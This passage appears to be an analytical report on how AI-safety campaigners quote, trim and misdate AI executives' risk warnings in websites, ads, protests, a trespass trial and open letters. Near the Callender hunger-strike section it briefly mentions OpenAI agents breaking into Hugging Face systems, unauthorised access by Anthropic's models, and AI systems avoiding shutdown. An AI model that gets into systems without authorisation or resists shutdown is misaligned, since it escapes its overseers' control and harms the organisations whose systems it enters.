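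The headline goes further than the statement. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not say that the dangers were equally large. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had made the same exaggeration before ControlAI did, with a headline announcing a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Hassabis later said he would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits, and that he had signed to show the risk was real although nobody knew the percentage.

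A second page on the site, ControlAI's *Extinction from AI*, uses quotations more loosely. It says that extinction means the death of everyone, everywhere, then introduces a set of quotations as being about "the risk of extinction from superintelligence". One is Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent, which he gave for something going wrong on the scale of civilisation. The page gives no dates for the company heads' quotations. Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity appears directly above his 2025 description of OpenAI as a superintelligence company, so a reader could think both came from the same interview.

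ControlAI also claims on that page that AI companies believe the benefits of superintelligence "are worth risking human extinction". None of the executives it quotes there says this. Zuckerberg, for instance, talks only about hiring and spending. A company could also build something it thinks is dangerous because it expects a rival to build it anyway. Musk's remark to The Economist about the stop button comes closer to the view ControlAI describes, but he is not on the page.

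PauseAI relies less on individual executives. On its front page, it quotes Hinton, Russell, Stephen Hawking, Alan Turing and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, along with two joint statements, but no company head by name. It keeps a separate page of quotations. In one flyer, PauseAI says that "the CEOs of every major AI company" have warned of existential risk, and it cites the 2023 statement as its source. This is an overstatement, because Meta was not among the signatories. PauseAI does say in the flyer that there is "not complete consensus" and names LeCun, then at Meta, as a dissenter.

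Some supporters have wanted clearer sourcing. In an online discussion, *PauseAI version of "signatories" on webpage*, one contributor complained that PauseAI's references to worried public figures were "all over the place" and proposed a plain list of names, "Not bloated with quotes", with footnotes citing what each person had said or signed.

### Amodei, Musk and Russian roulette

PauseAI also ranks people by their odds of catastrophe in its *List of p(doom) values*. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose estimate Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives as 99.99 per cent, is at the top, and LeCun is near the bottom. PauseAI has inserted other ways to die among the names: ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest, one pull in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs and buildings) and a shark attack. Amodei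 is just above the single pull, and Musk is a little below it.

With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the chance of dying over n pulls is:

1 − (5/6)^n

That comes to about 17 per cent for one pull and 84 per cent for ten. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent includes the one-pull figure, and its midpoint of 17.5 per cent is just above it. A ranking gives him a single place, so it does not show how wide his range is.

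The comparisons also mix risks over different periods. The shark and BASE jumping figures each cover a year, but most of the people on the list gave no period for their estimates. The figures are not equally reliable either, because anyone with good records can count BASE jumping deaths, whereas a p(doom) is an opinion.

PauseAI warns readers of its p(doom) list that people define the term differently and often leave out the time horizon, which makes comparison "a bit difficult". It also explains that doom can include a social collapse after a cyberattack. In its website index, however, PauseAI describes the same list as showing how likely researchers think it is that AI "will cause human extinction".

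The estimates depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. A note on the list reports that specialists in one forecasting study put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12 per cent and the chance of what PauseAI calls "x-risk", or existential risk, at 3 per cent. Pause IA, the French branch, translates "x-risk" as extinction in its *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*. If Amodei thought a quarter of catastrophes would kill everyone, the proportion those figures imply, his probability of extinction would be between 2.5 and about 6 per cent, which would put him well below Musk on a list restricted to extinction.

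Early test versions of the list included some of the detail missing from the current one. In one, PauseAI noted that Hinton's figure was for extinction within 30 years if AI went unregulated, and that Buterin's was for an AI takeover. In what seems to be a later version, PauseAI changed Hinton's period to 20 years and left out the condition about regulation. The current list gives Hinton's figure without the event, the period or the condition.

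Below the ranking, PauseAI tells readers that however high their p(doom) is, they probably agree that AI companies should not gamble with everyone's future. This is the argument from consent, so a small error in Amodei's ranking would hardly matter.

### Quotations compared with the originals

The wording on ControlAI's quotation page is mostly accurate. The larger distortions appear when other people copy, shorten and combine the quotations. An online video about AI risk is a good test case because its makers published their references as *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*.

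**Altman on the end of the world.** ControlAI prints Altman's July 2015 sentence in full, including the joke about great companies. The video's source list keeps the joke but shortens the opening to "AI will most likely lead to the end of the world", dropping "I think" and "probably", and cuts the closing words about serious machine learning. The changes make Altman sound a little surer, though a reader can still tell that he was not giving a sober forecast.

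Altman wrote his line about the greatest threat in February 2015, but the source list dates it to 2023. The list cites a Washington Post profile of Altman, so its compilers may have mistaken the article's year for the year of the remark. The mistake weakens the campaigners' case, because Altman was selling ChatGPT by 2023, and the early date is one of their best replies to the objection that such warnings are marketing.

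ControlAI quotes Altman's whole "lights out for all of us" sentence but none of the surrounding passage. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a collection marked as an early draft, includes more of the passage. Altman described the good case before the bad one, and afterwards said he was worried about accidental misuse. An attentive reader can infer from the phrase "the bad case" that there was a good one. Omitting the part about misuse is more serious, because someone who sees only the quotation will probably picture a superintelligence escaping control.

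ControlAI's quotation of Musk on killer robots includes both of Senator Cruz's questions, both of Musk's percentages and his period of five to ten years, and ends there. Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’* has a longer version, in which Musk also says that the glass is 80 to 90 per cent full and predicts billions of humanoid robots. Creepy Catalog is an entertainment site, but the extra material is consistent with the optimistic forecast Musk had given Joe Rogan a month earlier. ControlAI kept the optimistic half of the Rogan forecast, so it does not always cut good news.

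ControlAI quotes Hinton putting the odds of catastrophe above 50 per cent and includes his explanation of why he does not usually give this figure. The source list ends the quotation before that explanation. Elsewhere, the source list copies another group's list that puts Hinton at 10 per cent, so a reader who finds both figures cannot tell why they differ.

Pichai's remark about the "underlying risk" would be easy to abuse in the same way, but ControlAI prints it with the optimistic sentences that came before it.

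The worst case is a post by an X account called ai_ctrl, which combined two remarks that Shane Legg of DeepMind made more than thirteen years apart. In June 2011 he answered a question about extinction within a year of human-level AI with "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." In January 2025 he said that his old prediction of human-level AI by 2028 still seemed about right, which implied a 50 per cent chance of it within three years. The post mentioned 2011 but left out "I don't know".

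Another account, AISafetyMemes, then shortened this to a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within three years and "5-50% chance of extinction ONE YEAR LATER". Multiplying the two would give a 2.5 to 25 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives by early 2028 and kills everyone within about a year. Legg made no such forecast. The post combined his 2011 guess about extinction with a 2025 timeline for human-level AI. The video's source list cites both posts and dates the one from ai_ctrl to 2023, two years before the remark that prompted it.

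### Musk on Fox News

Paid advertising has used the executives' words less than the websites have. The clearest example is a television campaign by the newly formed Alliance for Secure AI. According to The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025), the Alliance launched two advertisements in the Washington area on 30 June 2025, for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

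The advertisement aimed at conservatives ran on Fox News and Newsmax. It opened with Cruz asking Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity and Musk replying, "Likely 20 percent". It then cut to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, warning that what technology companies call productivity means eliminating human workers.

The version for MSNBC and CNN featured no executive. Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcaster, called AI "the single most disruptive thing to hit labor markets — ever", and Senator Bernie Sanders warned viewers that their jobs would not be there in 10 or 15 years. Both versions discussed jobs, but only the one for conservatives mentioned annihilation. The Alliance seems to have chosen Musk partly for his standing with conservatives, so his appearance does not show that it thought an AI executive's confession would persuade everyone.

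If The Hill transcribed the clip in full, the Alliance had cut "maybe 10%", the five-to-ten-year period and the prediction of prosperity. The first two cuts make little difference to the industrial-risk argument, because even Musk's lowest estimate is far above the British safety limit. But viewers would still have thought Musk was more pessimistic than he had sounded when talking to Cruz.

The advertisements launched while Congress was debating Trump's budget bill, which contained a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Daily Caller News Foundation names Cruz among the supporters of this moratorium, so the Alliance was using a question from one of the moratorium's backers to make Republicans uneasy about AI. On 1 July, the day after the launch, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Daily Caller News Foundation attributes the defeat partly to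 Republican opposition, though one day of advertising is unlikely to have contributed much.

Cruz has since used the exchange himself. On the television programme *The View* in September 2026, a presenter asked him what Congress would do about AI after Jacob Coxon's warning. Cruz brought up Musk's answer and his own reaction, which Creepy Catalog quotes as "Holy crap".

### Billboards and online video

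In autumn 2025 an anonymous group put up billboards for Replacement.AI, a fake company, in New York's Times Square and at two sites in San Francisco. One billboard, which quotes no executive, advertises an AI that does your daughter's homework, reads her bedtime stories, "Romances her" and "Deepfakes her", according to Futurism's transcription.

SFist (2025) reports that Altman's "end of the world" remark is the top testimonial on the company's website. The site also advertises HUMBERT, an imaginary language model for children that would "replace humans at every developmental milestone" (quoted in The Decoder). Satire is a fairer setting for Altman's remark than a list of forecasts, because he was half joking and the site includes the punchline. But visitors surrounded by invented slogans may assume that his words are invented too. Those who click through eventually reach a ready-made message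 to their political representatives about "unsafe AI development", which Gazetteer SF's writer found disappointing after such an elaborate joke.

Other groups sponsor people who already have an audience online. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where creators of videos about romance novels, climate change and technology tips got advice on explaining how rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Errors like those in the video's source list matter more with this kind of promotion, because a creator new to the subject will probably work from someone else's collection of quotations.

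### Why Protect What's Human left the executives out

Campaigns with other messages have had larger budgets. Public First Action, an AI safety group, announced a $15 million project to support Republican politicians who favour limits on AI. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes more than $7 million of advertising that features four members of Congress, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton.

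The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, made a similar choice in its Protect What's Human campaign, which began on 9 February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, says that FLI could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, reports that the state's share was $1.2 million, for television, streaming and online advertisements.

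Neither of the campaign's two advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", quotes an executive or mentions extinction. They show farmers, carpenters, parents and children. The narrator of one says "our hands built America". According to Combs's *Protect what's human*, the narrator of the other asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and says that machines cannot raise children. Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.ai and Google after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign.

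FLI still worried about extinction. A few months earlier it had organised a petition to prohibit superintelligence, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, told Cardinal & Pine that AI posed risks "to the human race as a whole". But the campaign was meant for people outside Washington and Silicon Valley who, in Hardin's words, "are already feeling AI's impact". Aguirre mainly argued that companies are designing AI to replace people, "not just in jobs" but as companions, therapists and lovers. Viewers have no way to check a p(doom), but they can check this claim against what they see on a teenager's phone or in a round of redundancies.

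The theme also fits what FLI wanted from state legislators. Aguirre called for outside safety tests before companies release an AI system, comparing them with the tests that drugs must pass, and a state can require such tests. Odds of human extinction are an argument for an international ban, which no state legislature can enact. Public opinion gave FLI another reason to prefer the theme. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports a Seismic Foundation finding that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI.

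Elsewhere, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) quotes the industry's ambitions rather than its warnings. Its page asking the public to act cites the stated aim of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook to build AI that can do every task a human can, beside an advertisement with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that the companies are promising investors they can replace much of the workforce. The objection that such statements are marketing has little force here, because a sales pitch is good evidence of what a company is trying to sell, even if it exaggerates how soon the product will work.

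## Placards, marches and hunger strikes

Street protesters mostly paraphrase AI executives instead of quoting them. In reporters' and organisers' accounts of the main protests between February 2025 and December 2026, the slogans on placards and in chants are the protesters' own. The executives come up in interviews, press releases and preparations for a trial, usually as part of the argument from recklessness, the claim that they know the danger and carry on anyway.

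### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist who had once fasted for two weeks over climate change, set up a folding chair near an entrance to Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. His chalkboard read "Hunger Strike Day 1, Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!", according to a profile in UnHerd (Morgan, 2026). Reichstadter had co-founded Stop AI, a group that blocks office doors and wants a permanent international ban on AI as capable as humans, but had left the month before.

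Reichstadter delivered a letter asking Amodei to stop developing frontier AI, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). On X he appealed to Anthropic's "management, directors and employees to immediately stop their reckless actions" and to repair the harm they had already done. Neither the chalkboard nor that appeal mentions Amodei's odds of catastrophe. On the ninth day he came closer to using the executives' own words against them, telling Wilkins in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". That charge depends on the companies knowing the danger, and the best public evidence that they do is their executives' own warnings.

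Amodei did not reply. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes because his "body was beginning to shut down", as Gazetteer SF quotes him.

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, and Denys Sheremet began a second hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters a few days after Reichstadter began his. Trazzi wrote to Hassabis, and told Dazed that in choosing a demand he had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to" within a couple of weeks. By Trazzi's account, a close colleague passed the letter on to Hassabis. Trazzi then fainted and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Sheremet meant to continue, but the London strike ended before Reichstadter's did. DeepMind did not respond either.

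### Asking executives to back a pause

The marches of early 2026 followed Trazzi's approach and asked company heads for a public statement. On 28 February PauseAI's British branch, a new group called Pull the Plug and other organisations marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at "more than 300" in its press release that day, but gave a figure of around 500 on another page. The lower figure is safer because the organisers had no reason to undercount. They called the march the largest ever held specifically about AI.

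The marchers demanded that the heads of leading AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI pointed out that Hassabis had already said he would support one in principle, and asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to say the same. It also cited the joint statement of May 2023, which it described as a warning of "a severe risk to humanity". This description was milder than the statement's own wording, which refers to extinction.

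Hassabis's support for a pause is more useful to campaigners than a p(doom). An executive accused of recklessness can answer that a rival would build the same thing if he stopped. That excuse would be much weaker if every company head promised to pause if the others did, at least among the companies that had promised. However, support "in principle" is easy to offer if the speaker expects the condition never to be met.

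The most alarming odds in the press release came from Stuart Russell, who said most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if companies succeed in building a superintelligence. He compared this to Russian roulette with everyone on the planet. His range assumes superintelligence is built, which partly explains why it is so far above the 5 per cent median that PauseAI gives elsewhere for AI researchers. Pull the Plug's spokesperson did not mention extinction, but applied the argument from consent to products already in use, saying politicians were giving AI the power to change lives and hurt children "and we didn't get any say in it".

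On 21 March nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Musk's xAI. Trazzi, by then an organiser of Stop the AI Race, told local reporters that AI able to improve itself could cause human extinction. Futurism quotes him as adding, "It's not only me and other researchers saying this, it's the lab CEOs themselves". He named no executive and gave no figure. His claim is fair with regard to extinction, since Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement, but that statement does not mention self-improvement and so does not support that part of his warning.

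The San Francisco organisers wanted each company to commit publicly to a pause that would take effect if all the leading laboratories stopped at once. Dada (2026) reports in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* that they also complained that Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause under certain conditions. That complaint is easier to defend than one about a forecast, because it doesn't depend on what Amodei meant by 25 per cent. Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. None of the three companies responded publicly.

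### The marches of autumn 2026

Stop the AI Race returned on 17 September with a smaller crowd. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reported that "dozens" walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall. The route passed Dreamforce, a technology conference whose speakers included Altman and Amodei. Marchers chalked "Extinction is on the table" on the pavement, a slogan of their own rather than a quote from an executive.

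Much of what the protesters now wanted was beyond the executives' power. They urged the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency, and they called for a treaty limiting what advanced AI can do. They also asked employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to resign. Trazzi even presented the executives as allies, saying that industry leaders had asked the American government to regulate AI and that it had refused. Amodei called for slower development that same month, so a statement of concern from him was no longer worth much to the protesters.

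In November hundreds of people marched in London with PauseAI's British branch, according to Yeni Şafak. The three marchers it quotes all feared extinction or an existential risk, but none cited the head of an AI company. Chris, a 33-year-old who admitted that his fear sounded "very science fiction", appealed to "a lot of people who are experts". He could have strengthened his case by adding that some of those experts run AI companies, since quoting executives is most useful to a speaker who expects listeners to think him a crank.

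Anthropic's IPO that month drew several protests. Stop AI gathered outside the company's headquarters on 17 November and sang that without action "we kiss our privacy goodbye", as quoted in KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). Two days later, when trading began, about three dozen people from two groups had gathered there by 11 a.m., and about 30 protested in New York, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which summarises a Guardian report.

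The San Francisco signs read "Ban RSI" and "RSI - Really stupid idea", referring to recursive self-improvement. Africanews' *US* (2026) also records a chant about artificial superintelligence (ASI): "ASI is not a race, build it at a human pace". In New York, the flags linked AI to oligarchs, war and immigration enforcement. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that Stop AI members sat down in front of Anthropic's doors at noon and that police arrested four of them at the building owner's request.

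None of these slogans quotes Amodei, though he would have been an obvious choice. Sydney von Arx of the group Ban RSI called for a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, and UA.News adds that Amodei himself had warned that the process could outpace people's ability to control it.

Organisers may also leave the executives' warnings out of their slogans for fear of frightening people off. Stop AI used to march behind a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", which goes further than any remark by a company head except Altman's half-joke about the end of the world. Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, became the group's leader in the autumn of 2025 and widened its message beyond extinction. He told The Daily Californian that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

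### Stop AI on trial

Stop AI came closest to making an executive answer for his words in a criminal court. On Saturday 22 February 2025, its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*.

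One demonstrator told a reporter for KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* that OpenAI had "no proof" that a smarter-than-human system would stay safe forever, and should not build one without such proof. The demonstrators' case that day did not depend on anything Altman had said. It was close to the version of the industrial-risk argument that does not require a percentage, although no regulator asks any industry to prove permanent safety.

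The activists said they had a "right of necessity" to act, invoking a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In November 2025 an investigator for the defence climbed on stage during an event with Altman and the basketball coach Steve Kerr and served Altman with a subpoena to testify. The aim, as quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, was for him to "testify to the fact that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Stop AI announced that a jury of ordinary people would for the first time consider "the extinction threat that AI poses to humanity".

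The court postponed the trial of Reichstadter, his co-founder Sam Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, which was due to start that month. A judge left the question of Altman's testimony to whoever would preside, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. The court quashed the subpoena in December, so Altman never had to testify under it. Kaufmyn told reporters at a later hearing that her lawyers hoped to issue it again.

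It is doubtful how much Altman's evidence would have helped. In California a defendant who pleads necessity has to show that

1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm,
2. she had no adequate legal alternative,
3. her act did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avert,
4. she believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed so too, and
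5. she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

Altman's warnings bear mainly on whether a reasonable person could share Kaufmyn's fear. A juror who thinks it eccentric to worry about extinction may reconsider after hearing that the head of the company whose door was chained has voiced the same fear. But the warnings are weak evidence of an emergency, because Altman attached no dates to them, and they don't address legal alternatives. It is also unclear whether locking an office door on a Saturday afternoon slows the training of an AI model in a data centre elsewhere.

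The rules of evidence may explain why the defence wanted Altman to testify in person. A defendant can generally repeat what she has read to explain why she was afraid, but a remark made outside court is usually hearsay if she offers it as proof that AI is dangerous. California has an exception for statements against the speaker's own interest, which follows the same reasoning as the argument from admission. But the exception applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, and a prosecutor could have used the objection that such warnings are marketing to argue that Altman's had done him no harm.

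Kaufmyn, then 68, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Russell was her expert witness. Accounts of the trial do not mention the defence presenting any executive's statement to the jury. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to her lawyer, the judge later dismissed the interference count because of free-speech concerns.

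David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal who supports her, said the jury had rejected the necessity defence. Jurors could have done so while accepting that AI is dangerous, since the defence fails if any one element is not proved.

The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She surrendered on 14 August. Democracy Now!, which interviewed her from jail, said she was believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes her as saying, before she went to jail, that "these CEOs and AI experts know the dangers, and they are pursuing it anyway". By then she and her fellow organisers were turning from executives to San Francisco's City Hall because, she said, legislators were "the ones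 that need to stop those companies".

### "AI might kill everyone"

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 23 November 2026, four days after its shares started trading. He published eight conditions and said he would stop if any one was met. The easiest for Anthropic to meet is to put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.

He also specified that the warning should explain instrumental convergence, the idea that acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown may be useful to AI systems with very different goals. It would also state how long researchers have discussed the risk of extinction and refer users to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

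Callender's other conditions for leaving are far more demanding or outside Anthropic's control. He would leave if Anthropic halted all AI research and training and spent at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He would also leave if governments ratified a treaty that stops AI development, or if California or the federal government used executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement. The remaining conditions are that someone produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, he finds a better use for his time, civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours, or his health falls below limits he has set.

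The label shows how the demand on executives has changed. In September 2025 Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop. The marchers of February and March 2026 asked company heads to endorse a pause. Callender would settle for Anthropic telling its customers roughly what it has already told its investors. The change is not general. The larger protests that autumn asked governments for bans and treaties, and Callender would prefer those too. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him as saying that the company should stop self-improvement, lobby for a treaty and "directly warn their users about their product".

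Callender's phrase "AI might kill everyone" is close to what Anthropic's own staff said in September and, as TechSpot points out, to the wording of the prospectus.

1. Anthropic has warned investors that advanced AI could endanger humanity.
2. Its customers, like everyone else, bear the same danger.
3. A company that warns one group of a danger ought to warn others who bear it.
4. Therefore Anthropic should warn its customers.

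This argument avoids two weaknesses of others that quote a company's own words. It needs no percentage, because "might" covers almost any probability. It also holds even if the original warning was insincere, because the company would then have to explain why it told investors something it did not believe. Competition is also a weaker excuse here, because a label on Claude would give a rival no technical lead, though it might win the rival some customers.

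The third premise is the weak one. Securities law gave Anthropic a reason to warn investors, but no equivalent law requires chatbots to carry a notice about extinction. A product label also normally describes the product it is on, as a cigarette warning does, whereas Hubinger's fears, for example, are mainly about future models. Callender's heading also omits the prospectus's condition about weak safeguards.

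Callender could partly answer the point about current products by citing the unauthorised access by Anthropic's own models disclosed in the prospectus, instead of an attack by OpenAI's agents. Even an accurate label would not answer the argument from consent, because customers who gave up Claude would still bear the risk.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with him around a table of empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment (*A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, 2026). Callender has said he could go 40 days or more without food, and that if Anthropic adds the label he will take the same demand to OpenAI. A photograph from 30 November shows him with a sign calling on the company to stop doing "REALLY STUPID IDEA". He was still there on 2 December, his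 tenth day, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

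## Open letters and testimony to legislators

Campaigners who write to companies or legislators usually ask for something specific, and their readers may check the quotations. A warning about disaster can explain why somebody should act, but campaigners can more easily base a demand on what a company has said it will do or what its chief executive thinks governments should do.

### Three open letters

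The best-known letter about AI, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), used OpenAI's own statement about policy to argue for a pause. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They quoted OpenAI's view that "At some point, it may be important to get independent review" before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. They replied, "We agree. That point is now."

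OpenAI had promised very little. The phrases "may be important" and "at some point" committed it to no action or date, so the signatories supplied the date themselves. They also asked for a halt, which went further than OpenAI's statement. A company could pass an independent review within weeks, and slower growth in computing power would not require it to stop training. Even so, the quotation made it harder for OpenAI to reject outside review. The company could hardly call it a bad idea, only a premature one, which invited the question of when the time would come. Altman objected to the letter's details but not its principle, saying it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

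The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" said that "top AI labs" acknowledged "profound risks to society and humanity", citing two press interviews in a footnote. Altman said in one that he was "a little bit scared", and Hassabis urged caution in the other. These interviews are thin support for "profound risks", and Altman's 2015 blog post would have been stronger evidence.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts 31,810 signatures, but some signatories did not fully agree with what the letter asked for. That May, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed it, told senators he took the letter "spiritually not literally", according to CIO Dive. He was unsure whether anyone needed to pause work on systems beyond GPT-4.

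Current and former employees of AI companies made a narrower request in June 2024. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) lists dangers that range from deeper inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". It adds that "AI companies themselves have acknowledged these risks", with a footnote each for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and six signed anonymously.

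The footnotes support some parts of the list better than others. The DeepMind quotation is about cyberattacks, deception, weapons and unintended harmful actions. Anthropic is quoted as saying that "the consequences could be dire" if a system more competent than human experts had goals that conflicted with ours. Only OpenAI's statement that it would "operate as if these risks are existential" comes close to mentioning extinction. The ninth footnote contains better evidence, a quotation from the extinction statement of May 2023. The signatories cite it as the view of "other AI experts", although the heads of all three companies had signed it.

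Their request needs only a modest admission from the companies.

1. The companies accept that their technology carries serious risks.
2. They know much more about those risks than outsiders do, and have little obligation to share it.
3. Employees know some of it too, but confidentiality agreements stop them from telling the public.
4. Therefore the companies should let them speak.

The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The objection that companies exaggerate the danger for publicity does little to weaken these demands, because employees who were free to speak could also tell the public about any exaggeration.

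FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, quotes no executives. In thirty words, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely, and strong public support. A copy of the statement includes an introductory paragraph that mentions only the companies' "stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade". That admission supports a prohibition better than executives' catastrophe odds would, because it shows that companies are trying to build superintelligence. A policy commitment would have been harder to find, since the leading companies had not promised not to build it.

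Stuart Russell came closest to the own-words argument, in a press release that FLI's website dates to the following March. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as wanting proper safeguards on something that, "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction". That description fits Musk's odds better than it fits the other company heads' statements. In the same release, FLI's Anthony Aguirre argued from consent, complaining that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK".

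### Why a promise is easier to enforce than a probability

If a company has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, outsiders can ask to see the tests. A probability of disaster is very hard to catch out. Suppose a listener thinks the chance of annihilation within ten years is either 20 per cent, Musk's higher figure, or 1 per cent, and considers the two equally likely. Ten years then pass safely. A safe decade had an 80 per cent chance if Musk's figure was right and a 99 per cent chance if the lower one was, so by Bayes' rule:

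P(20% was right, given a safe decade) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.45

After ten years without a catastrophe, her confidence in Musk's figure would have fallen only from 50 to 45 per cent. If the catastrophe had happened, nobody would be alive to see that he was right. Musk can also change his figure at any time without breaking a promise.

A legislator can copy a promise into a bill because it describes an action, but a gloomy quotation needs much more argument to support a law. A press release from Stop AI (2025) quotes Altman's "lights out for all of us" and his half-joke about the end of the world, then demands that governments permanently ban artificial general intelligence. To justify the ban, the group has to add its own argument that no experiment could show that a system smarter than all of humanity would stay safe forever. The footnotes are also uneven, and the one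 for the end-of-the-world line leads to a survey of AI researchers instead of the 2015 event where Altman said it.

Quoting promises has drawbacks too. A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, as the San Francisco marchers accused Anthropic of doing. Campaigners who ask only that a company keep its word will get no more than it has already offered, so this approach does little for those who want a ban.

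### Altman's answers to the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Blumenthal reading out Altman's February 2015 warning that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own biggest nightmare. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was, and "whether you share that concern".

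Altman said that AI would eliminate some jobs and create better ones, and that he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future. He did not describe a nightmare or correct Blumenthal's reading of the 2015 sentence, which was about the survival of humanity. He also said that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". That was beside the point, because GPT-4 was not the kind of superhuman machine the 2015 sentence was about.

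Altman may have talked about jobs only because Blumenthal had just raised them, so his answer was not clearly an evasion. But Marcus, who was also testifying, said he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is".

Blumenthal gave Altman a second chance to answer. Altman said his worst fear was that "we, the field, the technology, the industry" would cause significant harm to the world. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he added. This was more candid, but he still did not mention extinction or say how the harm would happen or how likely it was. Blumenthal then called on the next senator. Two weeks later, Altman signed the joint statement about extinction.

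CNN (2023) quoted the answer about jobs, while CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) put "go quite wrong" in its headline. Blumenthal would have learned more by asking whether Altman still believed the sentence and what he had meant by it. In October 2025, Altman answered "Yes" when someone asked him roughly the first question.

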